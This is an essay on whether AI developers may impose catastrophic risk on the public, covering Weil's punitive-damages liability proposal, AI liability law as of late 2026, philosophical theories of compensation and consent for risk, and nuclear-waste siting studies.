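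Weil would apply strict liability to frontier AI, as courts already do to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI with these "abnormally dangerous" activities, which can do great harm even when the people who carry them out are careful. He would also add punitive damages, which courts normally award on top of compensation to punish malicious or reckless conduct. When AI causes a smaller harm that the developer can pay for, these damages would charge the developer for the catastrophe it had risked.

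Suppose a new AI system has a 1-in-100 chance of causing an accident that does $100 million of damage, and a 1-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $1 million from the accident and $10 million from the catastrophe. The developer would be bankrupt or gone after a catastrophe, so ordinary liability costs it only about $1 million on average. A $3 million safety measure that halves both risks would prevent $5.5 million of expected harm but reduce the developer's expected liability by only about $500,000, so a developer that cares only about money won't buy it.

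Now suppose the accident happens and a court adds punitive damages. To make the developer bear the $10 million expected loss from the catastrophe, the court divides that sum by the 1% chance of the accident, which gives $1 billion. Adding the $100 million in compensation brings the total to $1.1 billion. Before the accident, the developer therefore faces an expected cost of $11 million. The safety measure would cut this by $5.5 million, so spending $3 million on it now makes financial sense.

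One weakness is that the developer could try to prevent only the accident. Suppose it spends $3 million on a filter that halves the chance of the accident but does nothing about the catastrophe. If the court's award stays at $1 billion, the developer still saves $5.5 million, although the filter prevents only $500,000 of expected harm. The filter would also prevent some of the small accidents that warn people about larger dangers. Weil accepts that this is a problem, and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. A court would need to know a great deal about AI safety to apply this rule.

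The court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the chance in the example were 1 in 100,000, the punitive award would be $10 billion. A defender of Weil can reply that a regulator has to make similar guesses when deciding how strict to be. But at Amodei's lower figure of 10%, the award would be $100 trillion. No firm could pay that, and firms' inability to pay is the problem the proposal was meant to solve. Weil also wants to require developers to carry insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). With risks that high, no insurer would sell the cover, so the requirement would amount to a ban.

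American constitutional law is another obstacle. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and the award in the example is exactly ten times. The Court had been more flexible in 1993, when it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. Weil's proposal would have a stronger legal basis in legislation than in a trial judge's novel ruling, though legislation must also respect the constitutional limit.

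Other critics doubt that courts should lead. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would use tort law mainly to fill gaps until regulators take over. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the central problem, which is that developers impose costs on others. Liability makes them count those costs when they decide what to build. His argument is good where a catastrophe is likely to follow smaller accidents of the same kind. But if the first serious failure is the catastrophe, nobody will ever bring the lawsuit that was meant to make developers count its costs.

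The money would also be oddly distributed. In the example, the accident victims collect $1 billion for a danger that everyone on Earth faced, while the girl in Azerbaijan gets nothing. Several states, including Indiana and Oregon, already take most of a punitive award for public funds. A legislature could do the same with the awards Weil proposes and share out the money, so that awards designed to deter developers would pay people for being exposed to the risk.

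### AI liability law in December 2026

No major jurisdiction has adopted anything like Weil's scheme. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The European Union has revised its Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. The revised directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes its manufacturer strictly liable for defects. Courts may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, where the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some losses of property and data. People can't claim under it for losing a job to AI or for being exposed to a risk that didn't harm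 them.

American states have taken small steps in this direction. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. Its 2025 law on frontier AI lets the state seek penalties from developers that break safety and reporting rules, but doesn't give injured people a new right to sue. A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025 went further, proposing strict liability to Smith's outsiders, people injured by AI systems they were not using.

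Congress may stop the states from going further. A draft House bill of June 2026 from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a federal duty of care for AI developers. The commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A duty to take reasonable steps comes from negligence law, so a developer that took those steps and still injured people could say that it had met its duty.

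Other federal proposals focus on harm by AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make agents' developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Trahan followed on 7 October with a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Its prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Democrats are preparing AI bills for after they take control in January, and company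 liability is among the subjects, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

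## The case for sharing gains as a condition of fair risk-taking

Under liability law, a company may take a risk and pay later if it hurts someone. Some philosophers think the company must also take the risk on fair terms, which include sharing the gains with the people it endangers. Their argument grew out of a problem with rights.

### The problem of paralysis

A right not to be put at risk is hard to confine to serious dangers. Smith's *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition* gives the example of a man making toast, who has roughly a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills his neighbour. A strict right against risk would forbid him to make toast, and would certainly forbid driving and flying. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

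One repair is to limit the right to risks above a threshold, such as 1 in 500,000. In Smith's counterexample, a man picks a six-chamber revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet, spins the cylinder and fires at someone who is asleep. The chance of a shot is 1 in 600,000, yet he has plainly violated the sleeper's rights. A threshold also misses risks spread over many people. In McCarthy's river example, the risk to each of the million people is below the threshold, but if the risks are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them dies. The philosopher Sune Holm argues that paralysis seems to defeat a right against risk unless someone can explain where the threshold lies, and that nobody has done so adequately.

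The exact threshold hardly matters for AI if Amodei is right, because his lower figure of 10% is 50,000 times as high as 1 in 500,000. But someone who put the risk of extinction at 1 in 10 million would have to say that imposing it infringes nobody's rights, even though it amounts to 800 expected deaths.

McCarthy offers the other solution, which is that every imposed risk infringes a right, but people may often go ahead if they compensate those they put at risk. Holm objects that this brings the paralysis back, because people would owe compensation for nearly everything they do. Smith worries that rights would carry too little weight if something as trivial as wanting toast could outweigh them.

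McCarthy still has to explain why firing the revolver is so much worse than making toast, and he argues that the gunman intends to impose a risk, while the man with the toaster only foresees one. Smith replies with the case of a man whose toaster is broken, and who fires the revolver because somebody has promised him a slice of toast if he does. This man does not intend to endanger the sleeper, but he is hardly better than a gunman who does. AI developers do not intend to endanger anyone either. If Smith is right, their lack of intent does little to excuse them unless the benefits they are pursuing are large.

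*Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) replaces the strict right not to be exposed to risk with a right not to be exposed to risk without sufficient reasons. This allows everyday activities such as making toast and driving, but someone then has to specify which reasons are sufficient.

### Hansson's condition

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, accepts that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, and proposes that a sufficient reason to override it must include a fair share of the benefits for the person at risk. Requiring everyone's actual consent would be too strict, because any resident could then stop a neighbour from driving or heating a house with coal. He tests a series of weaker rules and revises each one when it leads to a bad result.

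If people may impose any risk that does more good than harm in total, a polluting factory could endanger its neighbours as long as the rest of Sweden gained enough, even if the neighbours saw little of the money. Allowing a risk only when the person exposed gains more from it than she loses would protect the neighbours, but it would also stop nearly all traffic, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's drive across Stockholm.

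People can avoid this problem by trading risks. A driver accepts the danger from other people's cars in return for being allowed to drive her own. She can also trade different kinds of risk. She may live near a factory whose product she never uses, while using a product from a distant factory that pollutes the air of people who don't use it. If she benefits overall from these exchanges, she has less reason to complain about any one of them.

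Hansson imagines a society in which one class leads a protected life and another does all the dangerous work. The workers are slightly better off than they would be outside society, but the arrangement is unfair. He concludes that people may expose someone to a risk only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to her advantage and gives her a fair share of its benefits.

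To meet this condition, AI development would first have to leave the girl in Azerbaijan better off after accounting for the risk. Suppose she would otherwise live another 60 years, and AI has a 10% chance of killing her soon. If only years of life count, a good outcome would have to add about 6 years and 8 months to her life to offset that risk. At a risk of 25% it would have to add 20 years, and at 1% about 7 months. Higher income and easier work would also count in AI's favour, but only if they reached her village. Similarly, a new cancer drug sold in Boston wouldn't count if her family couldn't afford it.

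She would also need a fair share. If AI gave her eight extra months at a 1% risk and gave its shareholders trillions of dollars, she would come out slightly ahead, much like the workers in Hansson's divided society, but the arrangement would still fail his test. His condition supports benefit-sharing and rules out a developer that plans to keep nearly everything, but he doesn't say how large a fair share is.

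The girl's gains from vaccines and electricity shouldn't count as compensation for the risk of superintelligence, because she would have both whether or not anyone built it. A developer could count them under Hansson's condition by treating AI as part of a much larger system, modern technology as a whole, because the condition allows people to trade unlike risks and doesn't define where one system ends and another begins. But the fairer comparison is between her prospects with the new risk and her prospects without it.

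Hansson's condition also faces an objection he raises against theories based on hypothetical consent. He argues that people handle risk differently, and that no one has shown that cautious and bold people would agree to the same terms. His condition requires someone to judge whether the benefits outweigh the risk for each person, and cautious and bold people would disagree about that too.

### What one person could reasonably reject

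Contractualism is the theory that an act is wrong if any principle permitting it is one that some affected individual could reasonably reject. Its best-known defender, T. M. Scanlon, illustrates it with a technician named Jones, who is trapped under fallen equipment in a television transmitter room and getting painful electric shocks. The only way to free him is to interrupt a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes, which will annoy millions of viewers. Contractualists would interrupt the match, because they compare complaints one person at a time instead of adding the viewers' complaints together, and no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's.

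Contractualists disagree about how to weigh people's complaints when nobody knows yet who will be hurt. Ex ante contractualists judge each person's complaint by her prospects before the outcome, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing an arm gives her a complaint one-millionth as strong as if the loss were certain. Ex post contractualists judge complaints by the outcome they expect. If they can foresee that somebody will lose an arm, they count that person's complaint at full strength, even though they don't know who it will be.

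Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, compares the two views using a case about air travel borrowed from the philosopher Rahul Kumar. Ten million people live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being severely injured by debris falling from a plane. On average, ten of them will be injured, and if the risks are independent, the chance that nobody is injured is about 1 in 22,000. Debris hits one of them, Jeb, an Amish farmer tilling his field, and he loses an arm.

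Ex ante contractualists permit air travel because grounding every plane would burden each passenger more than a one-in-a-million risk of injury does. Ex post contractualists forbid it unless the injured receive compensation, because somebody will almost certainly lose an arm so that others can travel. Critics think this is reason enough to reject the ex post view, since so many ordinary activities injure a few people in a large population.

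Johann Frick has given the most appealing argument for the ex ante view. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) describes his example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of death. A parent thinking only of her own daughter would choose the riskier vaccine. If life in full health is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the riskier vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for the daughter, compared with 8 for the safer one. The same is true of every other child, so Frick thinks we can justify the riskier vaccine to each of them, although about 1,000 will die. Scanlon once took the ex post view but changed his position, crediting Frick's work.

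Rüger objects with a case in which a villain holds 26 hostages in separate boxes. The villain offers a choice between killing the one in the box made of weak glass and shooting at the other 25, who will survive behind stronger glass but be disfigured. Disfigurement lowers the value of each life from 10 to 9.5. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, every contractualist will save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the weak one. Killing that person then gives each hostage an expected value of about 9.62, against 9.52 for the alternative, so an ex ante contractualist must let the villain kill. Rüger can't see how making the boxes opaque could make that right. The objection is strong because somebody was already in the weak box, and the choice seems fair only because nobody could see who it was.

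### Fifty cents or half a million dollars

Both views allow for compensation. Suppose the airlines have taken every precaution, and society must choose between banning flights, allowing them without compensation, and allowing them with it. Jeb could reject the rule without compensation, because the rule with compensation gives him better prospects and still lets others fly. So Kumar thinks a fair rule on air travel would require due care and give anyone hurt a claim to compensation. In *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing* (2022), Yunmeng Cai argues that many common risks are by-products of a society's choice of institutions. She thinks those who impose such risks must guarantee victims enough compensation to reasonably reduce the harm.

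Endörfer accepts something like Cai's principle but denies that ex ante contractualists can defend it. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for a lost arm. The airlines could pay $500,000 to each person they injure, or they could pay 50 cents to everyone under the flight paths and nothing more to Jeb. A one-in-a-million chance of $500,000 is worth 50 cents on average, so someone who cares only about averages has no reason to prefer either. If the airlines raise the payment for exposure to $1, that person should prefer it. Endörfer's "callousness objection" is that it would be callous to tell Jeb, after he loses his arm, that the dollar was his compensation. Paying him 50 cents for exposure and $500,000 for the injury doesn't escape the objection, since the airlines could replace both payments with a flat $1, which is worth the same to him beforehand.

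Someone might reply that we would still have a duty to help Jeb, just as we would if he had fallen off his own barn. Endörfer answers that if this duty would give Jeb as much as $500,000, ex post contractualists can allow air travel too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage, that it forbids less. If the duty covers only bandages and a ride to hospital, Jeb gets neither an artificial arm nor his lost income, although other people could provide both at little cost.

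Cai replies that people under the flight paths would be less afraid if they knew they would receive compensation for an injury. Endörfer thinks that the fear of a one-in-a-million accident is small and that the airlines could add a few cents to cover it.

The reply from risk aversion is better. Most people dislike large losses enough to pay for insurance, so they would not accept 50 cents now in exchange for giving up a claim to $500,000 after an accident. Endörfer answers that they would still accept some sure payment, such as $10,000. His figure makes the answer look weaker than it is. Paying $10,000 to ten million people would cost $100 billion, while paying ten injured people $500,000 each would cost $5 million. Spread over 100 million passengers, that is $1,000 each against 5 cents, and a passenger could reasonably object to the difference. But a person with ordinary caution would probably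 settle for a few dollars. At $2 per person, the payments would cost each passenger 20 cents, which nobody could reasonably refuse to pay. Endörfer's objection therefore still holds, at least where the risk is tiny and the costs are spread over many people.

Endörfer prefers the ex post view, and he thinks compensation makes it much less restrictive than its critics suppose. If the injured receive enough compensation, their complaint no longer outweighs the passengers', and the flights are permissible. But he thinks it would still be wrong to aim a gun with five bullets in six chambers at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger, even if the stranger would be fully compensated, because such treatment is objectionable in itself. Those who would have to pay can also object if the compensation costs too much.

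Payment cannot compensate Jeb if the debris kills him. An ex post contractualist may still permit an activity that kills people if it prevents more deaths than it causes, as when ambulances run red lights on the way to emergencies. Air travel for pleasure cannot be defended this way, and Endörfer accepts that airlines should perhaps stop routing planes over people's homes.

### When everyone shares the same fate

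Endörfer does not discuss AI, and the following comparison extends the two contractualist views in a way that neither he nor the others have proposed. His cases involve many separate risks, so somebody is almost sure to be hurt, whereas an extinction risk would harm everyone or no one.

Two technologies could each give every one of 8 billion people a 1% chance of death. In the scattered case, each person's risk is independent of everyone else's, so the death toll would almost certainly be within 40,000 of 80 million. In the shared case, there is a 1% chance that all 8 billion people die and a 99% chance that nobody does. The average toll is 80 million in both cases.

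*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) describes a similar pair of cases on a smaller scale, where the expected number of deaths is one in both. In the first, each of 40 million Californians has an automated gun pointed at them, and each gun has an independent one-in-40-million chance of firing. In the second, a gas has a one-in-40-million chance of killing them all.

Ex ante contractualists must treat the scattered case and the shared case alike. Each person has a complaint against a 1% risk of death, which is 10,000 times as high as Jeb's risk of losing an arm. Contractualists weigh that complaint against the strongest objection to a ban. Suppose a cancer patient will die unless AI produces a cure, and there is a 20% chance that it will. She loses far more from a ban than a healthy person loses from a 1% risk. Since contractualists compare people one at a time, her complaint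 would outweigh all 8 billion others, even if she were the only patient in the world.

That is hard to believe, and it suggests that contractualists should sometimes add complaints together. Steuwer would allow this when each complaint is strong enough on its own to be relevant to the competing one. A 1% risk of death is plausibly relevant to a 20% chance of a cure, so the combined complaints of the 8 billion could outweigh the patient's.

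Even if the patient's claim prevails, the developer may not keep all the gains. A healthy person can use the argument about the three air-travel rules to reject a rule that permits AI without sharing, as long as a rule that permits it with sharing would improve her prospects and burden nobody else much. This is the best contractualist support for benefit-sharing, but it depends on sharing being feasible. Otherwise, the same reasoning would allow the developer to impose the risk without sharing the gains.

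Ex post contractualists treat the two cases differently. In the scattered case, they must forbid the technology unless it saves more lives than it takes, because they can foresee some 80 million deaths and nobody can compensate the dead. In the shared case, there is only a 1% chance that anyone dies. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable when the chance that at least one person suffers it is close to one. Below that level, he allows that the ex post view may discount complaints for improbability. Each person's complaint then shrinks to 1% of a complaint against certain death, as on the ex ante view. The ex post view might therefore allow a 1% risk of killing everyone, even though it would ground planes to save one farmer's life.

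Steuwer uses the gas case to argue that ex post contractualists cannot both discount unlikely harms and treat equal average losses equally. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, replies that they shouldn't want equal treatment, because they try to justify acts to actual people. When a death is certain, some actual person has a complaint, even if nobody knows who, whereas a merely possible death may leave no one with a complaint. Zameska therefore gives priority to complaints that someone is certain to have. This position is consistent, but applied to AI it ranks a 1% chance of extinction below scattered deaths that are sure to happen, even when the average toll is the same and although extinction would also leave nobody to rebuild.

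An ex post contractualist could try to avoid this by counting a 1% chance of a death as foreseeable. But a large building site may well carry a 1% chance that a worker dies, so this standard would forbid it too. A better response is to judge the rule instead of the single gamble, since Scanlon's test applies to principles. If a rule let every new AI system carry a separate 1% risk of extinction, extinction would be about 95% likely by the time developers had built 300 systems. She can foresee that outcome and reject the rule. She would have more trouble rejecting a rule that allowed only one such gamble.

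The two cases also differ in whether anyone could be compensated. More than 7.9 billion people would survive the scattered deaths and could support the families of the dead, whereas an extinction would leave no one to pay or receive compensation. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* makes a similar distinction between reversible risks, where compensation can correct an unfair burden, and irreversible ones, where compensation necessarily fails and society has to regulate fairly in advance.

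The callousness objection is also much weaker here. Leaving Jeb with a dollar is callous because others could easily give him more, but nobody could give anything to the victims of an extinction. Compensation for the risk must therefore improve people's prospects beforehand, either by paying them now or by giving them a binding claim on the gains if AI goes well. In the shared case, ex ante and ex post contractualists have the same reason to value such a claim, because both judge by people's prospects.

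Cai's argument for compensation also limits what compensation can justify. She holds that people can reject a risk if those who impose it could get a similar benefit with less risk. A developer that could halve the chance of extinction by testing its system for another year would therefore need a good reason not to wait, however generously it planned to share its gains. The cancer patient's need might be such a reason, since she may not live through the year, but the developer's wish to beat an equally careful rival would not.

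## The case that payment cannot license a catastrophic gamble

Hansson and the contractualists could allow a developer to endanger everyone without their consent if the terms are good enough. Other philosophers doubt that good terms can replace consent. A burglar who takes a television and leaves its full price is still a burglar. But a driver who dents a parked car and leaves her insurance details has done all that most of us would ask. Anyone who thinks payment cannot license a catastrophic gamble has to explain why building superintelligence is more like the burglary than the dented car.

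### Nozick's permission and its limits

In the chapter "Prohibition, Compensation, and Risk" of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974), Robert Nozick pictures each person's rights as a boundary and asks whether others must stay outside it or may cross it if they compensate her fully. He sees some reasons to let them cross. If the law punished every crossing without consent, people would live in fear of punishment for accidents. Sometimes nobody can get consent in advance, because the victim can't be identified or reached. And forbidding an act whose benefits are large enough to compensate for the damage would lose those benefits.

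An AI developer can't ask eight billion people for consent, so it meets this condition more clearly than anyone in Nozick's examples. But Nozick also limits the permission, and for AI those limits matter more than the permission itself.

Fear limits what compensation can justify. Someone who hears that a neighbour slipped, broke his arm and collected $2,000 may think the neighbour was lucky. But if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do," he will spend the month afraid, and the promise of another $500 won't calm him. A law that allowed arm-breaking for a fee would also frighten many people whose arms were never broken and who would receive nothing. Nozick concludes that the law may forbid acts that people fear even when they expect full compensation.

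The argument from fear covers people who are frightened by Amodei's estimates, but not the girl in Azerbaijan, who has never heard of them. Nozick asks in a footnote whether someone who imposes a risk could hand out tranquilizers instead of money. If fear were the only objection, a developer could also answer it by keeping the danger secret, even though secrecy would make its conduct worse.

The worry about dividing the gains, raised earlier by the girl's imaginary bargain, applies more widely. Bare compensation leaves the whole profit with whoever crosses the boundary, and Nozick thinks the best way to find a fairer price is to let the two sides bargain. Nozick also denies that bare compensation is enough when the damage is a by-product, because places to dump by-products have a market price too. This weakens the objection that the girl supplied nothing the developer needed, since by Nozick's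 reasoning she supplied somewhere to put the risk. Still, the argument shows only that the developer must pay more for permission to impose the risk.

The greater obstacle is that money cannot make up for some injuries. A rule that permits such an injury only if the victim is fully compensated forbids it in practice, because nobody can meet the condition. Death is the clearest example, but a person who faces only a chance of death can still be paid. Nozick considers whether society should forbid a risky act, permit it if the person responsible compensates anyone who is hurt, or permit it if the person responsible compensates everyone exposed. He admits that his theory gives no way to determine how small a risk must be before it stops violating rights. Where the harm is death, he suggests that paying everyone exposed might be "the next best alternative".

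He also describes how a living person could benefit from a payment that falls due only when she dies. Suppose a factory must pay $1 million to the heirs of anyone it kills, and each neighbour has a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. A neighbour could sell her right to the payment to a company that buys many such rights. The company would pay up to the right's average value, $100, which she could spend at once. The scheme fails for extinction because the company would no longer exist. It would also fail for a disaster that killed one person in ten, because at $1 million per death the developer would owe $800 trillion, several times what the whole world produces in a year.

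That leaves paying everyone in advance, which Nozick offers only as second best. He never settles on a general rule, but he does say when society owes compensation for banning a dangerous activity. It should compensate an epileptic it forbids to drive, because driving is a normal part of life and the ban puts him at a disadvantage. It owes nothing to a manufacturer it stops from using an unusually dangerous process, even if it was his most profitable option. A company a government stopped from building superintelligence would be in the manufacturer's position.

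### When compensation becomes a price

Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, denies that compensation can make it legitimate to impose risks without consent. On that view, he writes, compensation is "nothing but a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends". Compensation doesn't restore the victim's lost power to decide for himself whether to run the risk.

Madeleine Hayenhjelm develops this objection in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*. If compensation only has to leave the victim no worse off overall, then it costs little to compensate poor people for being wronged. Someone could do almost anything to a destitute woman as long as he paid for her food, housing and schooling. By that standard, a developer could settle with a village in Azerbaijan for much less than with a street in San Francisco, although people in both places stand to lose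 their lives.

A developer might say instead that the villagers wouldn't mind, since they would be just as happy with the risk and the money as with neither. Hayenhjelm accepts this reasoning for small favours, such as borrowing a partner's umbrella, but denies that we can infer consent from what people prefer. A voter who has read only one candidate's programme may prefer that candidate today, yet nobody else may cast her vote. The voter is entitled to decide for herself when she knows enough to choose. Most people know much less about superintelligence than that voter knows about the election.

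Hayenhjelm argues that a wrongful act also conveys that the victim's rights don't count for much, and that payment can repair the wrong only if the wrongdoer takes that message back by paying. The Bullingdon Club, a British students' dining club notorious for wrecking restaurants, supposedly paid generously for the damage and then did the same thing the next year. A child who breaks an antique gramophone and offers the owner her whole seashell collection has paid for almost none of the damage, but she has apologised. Hayenhjelm calls this apologetic compensation and thinks that, unlike the club's money, it can put a wrong right.

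She borrows the philosopher Kathleen Gill's list of what an apology contains. The person who apologises admits that the act happened, that it was wrong and that he was responsible. He also feels remorse and intends not to do it again. Nobody can sincerely offer that for something he is about to do. An AI company that paid everyone on Earth on Monday and began training a more dangerous system on Tuesday would be behaving like the Bullingdon Club. Payment in advance might persuade some people to accept the risk, but then their consent, rather than the payment, would license it.

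Hayenhjelm's argument has less force where there was no wrong to repair. The owner of the steamship Reynolds had to pay for the dock that his ship damaged in the storm, but nobody expected him to promise that his crew would cast off next time. Hayenhjelm cites the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who holds that compensation can restore the moral balance only when the infringement was justified. The storm justified keeping the Reynolds tied up, so paying for the damage could restore the balance. A share of an AI windfall could likewise do so if something else justified the gamble, but the share could not itself justify the gamble.

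Hayenhjelm does leave payment a role. Suppose everyone agrees that a nuclear power plant is worth the risk, but some people live beside it and others live far away. Paying the neighbours spreads the burden more fairly. The others can also sincerely regret having singled out the neighbours, as long as they put the next risky project somewhere else. An extinction risk endangers everyone equally, but the gains may be very unequal. A shareholder and the girl in Azerbaijan could both die, but only the shareholder stands to grow rich. If people had agreed to the gamble, sharing the windfall would make it fairer to the girl, but sharing could not replace their agreement.

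### Property rules and liability rules

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed 1972) gave lawyers their standard vocabulary for this dispute. Under a property rule, anyone who wants what you own must buy it at a price you accept. Under a liability rule, they may take or destroy it without your consent if they pay a value set by a court or another public body. A rule of inalienability forbids the sale even if both sides want it. The law can apply all three rules to the same house. A private buyer needs the owner's agreement, the government can take the house if it pays the official value, and a sale the owner agrees to while drunk is not binding.

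According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick's chapter treats rights as if only a liability rule protected them, except where proper compensation is impossible or very difficult. In those cases, rights work like property rules, and nobody may infringe them without consent. This exception clearly covers killing, but Nozick left open whether it covers imposing a risk of death.

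Calabresi and Melamed explain why a property rule can block projects that would benefit everybody. In their example, a town's 100,000 residents would each pay $100 to turn some land into a park, or $10 million in all. The land's 1,000 owners would each be content with $8,000, or $8 million in all. Both sides could gain, but the owners have a reason to hide their true price and hold out for more. If their demands add up to more than $10 million, the town gets no park. A liability rule solves this by letting the town take the land at an official price. Accidents need a liability rule for a similar reason, since a driver cannot bargain in advance with every pedestrian she might hit.

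Calabresi and Melamed then explain why the law doesn't simply charge a thief for what he steals. They argue that an official value is only an estimate, so the thief's willingness to pay it doesn't prove that he values the thing more than its owner does. He could also have made the owner an offer. Punishing him as well as making him pay stops people from turning property rules into liability rules whenever they like.

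Like the thief, an AI developer knows whom it will endanger, because it will endanger everyone, but like the driver, it cannot bargain with them all. If one person in a million refused at any price, 8,000 people would block it. On Calabresi and Melamed's reasoning, this obstacle to bargaining favours a liability rule.

But a liability rule is useless if it takes effect only after everyone is dead. Fennell (2007), in *Property and Half-Torts*, complains that writers on property overlook tort law's distinction between a risky activity and the harm it may cause. That distinction might save the liability rule, because a public body could price the exposure itself and let the developer go ahead after paying everyone. If money could license the gamble at all, this would be the most practical way to do so.

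Calabresi and Melamed's reasons for restricting payment for harm also apply to extinction. They accept that when the official price would be so high that nobody would pay it, a ban is cheaper than setting the price. They also accept limits on sale where nobody can value the harm objectively, and they mention the worry that pollution could leave future generations with damage they cannot reverse. In the case of extinction, people who do not yet exist cannot sell their right to be born into a living world.

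The other problem is who decides. When a town takes land for a park, it decides both that the park is worth having and what the owners will receive. A developer that chose its own gamble and set its own payment would give itself a power of compulsory purchase over everyone's life. Even someone who accepts liability rules should want a public authority to decide whether the developer may go ahead.

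### Offering money for nuclear waste

In 1993, when Switzerland was considering the village of Wolfenschiessen as a site for nuclear waste, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 residents whether they would vote to accept it. They then asked the same residents again with a yearly payment attached. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that support fell from 50.8% to 24.6%. In a second survey, of 206 residents, it fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. The offers went as high as $8,700 per person, but their size made no difference.

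The usual explanation is that people who had seen the site as a civic duty came to see it as a poor deal, an effect economists call crowding out. The money may also have made the site seem more dangerous, but few residents told Frey and Oberholzer-Gee that they linked a larger offer with a larger risk. The study had no comparison group that answered the question twice without an offer of money, so some people may have changed their minds simply because the interviewer raised the subject again.

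Other surveys give less dramatic results. *Public Attitudes Toward Siting a High‐Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (1990) surveyed 1,001 Nevadans about a site at Yucca Mountain. Rebates of $1,000, $3,000 or $5,000 a year for 20 years did not significantly reduce opposition, but opposition did not jump as it had in Switzerland. Nevadans cared more about the danger to future generations, and how dangerous they thought the site was depended partly on how much they trusted the Department of Energy. There is therefore better evidence that money often fails to win people over than that it drives them away.

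How a government chooses a site also affects whether people accept it. *Fair siting procedures* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1996) found that willingness to accept an unpleasant facility depended largely on its expected economic effects and risks, but that people were also more willing if they thought the rules for choosing a site were fair. *Fairness and competence in democratic decisions* (Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey, 1997) reports that the public does not always accept markets or lotteries as ways to allocate nuclear waste. The political scientists Maria Rosaria Di Nucci and Achim Brunnengräber have asked whether compensation might work better when people trust those who offer it. According to Freie Universität Berlin's *New publication of Maria Rosaria Di Nucci and Achim Brunnengräber* (2017), they assume that countries well advanced in planning or building a repository have preferred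 voluntary processes.

All these studies measure acceptance, or whether people will go along with a project. Legitimacy depends instead on whether those who impose the project have the right to do so. People may accept an illegitimate project because they are poor or tired of arguing, and they may resent a decision made by a fair vote. In *The Old Lady Visits Your Backyard*, Frey, Oberholzer-Gee and Eichenberger (1996) suggest that a "compensation cycle" can eventually win over host communities. Their title alludes to Friedrich Dürrenmatt's play *The Visit*, in which a rich old woman offers a poor town a fortune to kill one of its citizens. The townspeople refuse indignantly, then begin to buy things on credit, and finally kill him. Their acceptance of the offer does not convince the audience that the money made the killing right.

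The Swiss result may not carry over to AI. Some villagers were willing to take the waste because their country had to put it somewhere, and the offer of money may have weakened that motive. Few people feel a civic duty to let a private company risk their lives, so an AI developer's offer would have less sense of duty to weaken, though it might still look like a bribe.

### What could license the risk instead

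If each person understood the danger and freely accepted it, hardly anyone could object on their behalf. Many employees and shareholders of AI companies have done something close to this. But roughly two billion of the people at risk are children, and many adults have never heard of the danger, so a developer could not get everyone's consent even if it had the money and time to ask.

Democratic authorisation is more feasible. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence and did not ask for a share of the profits. They would lift the ban only once there was broad scientific consensus that developers would build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

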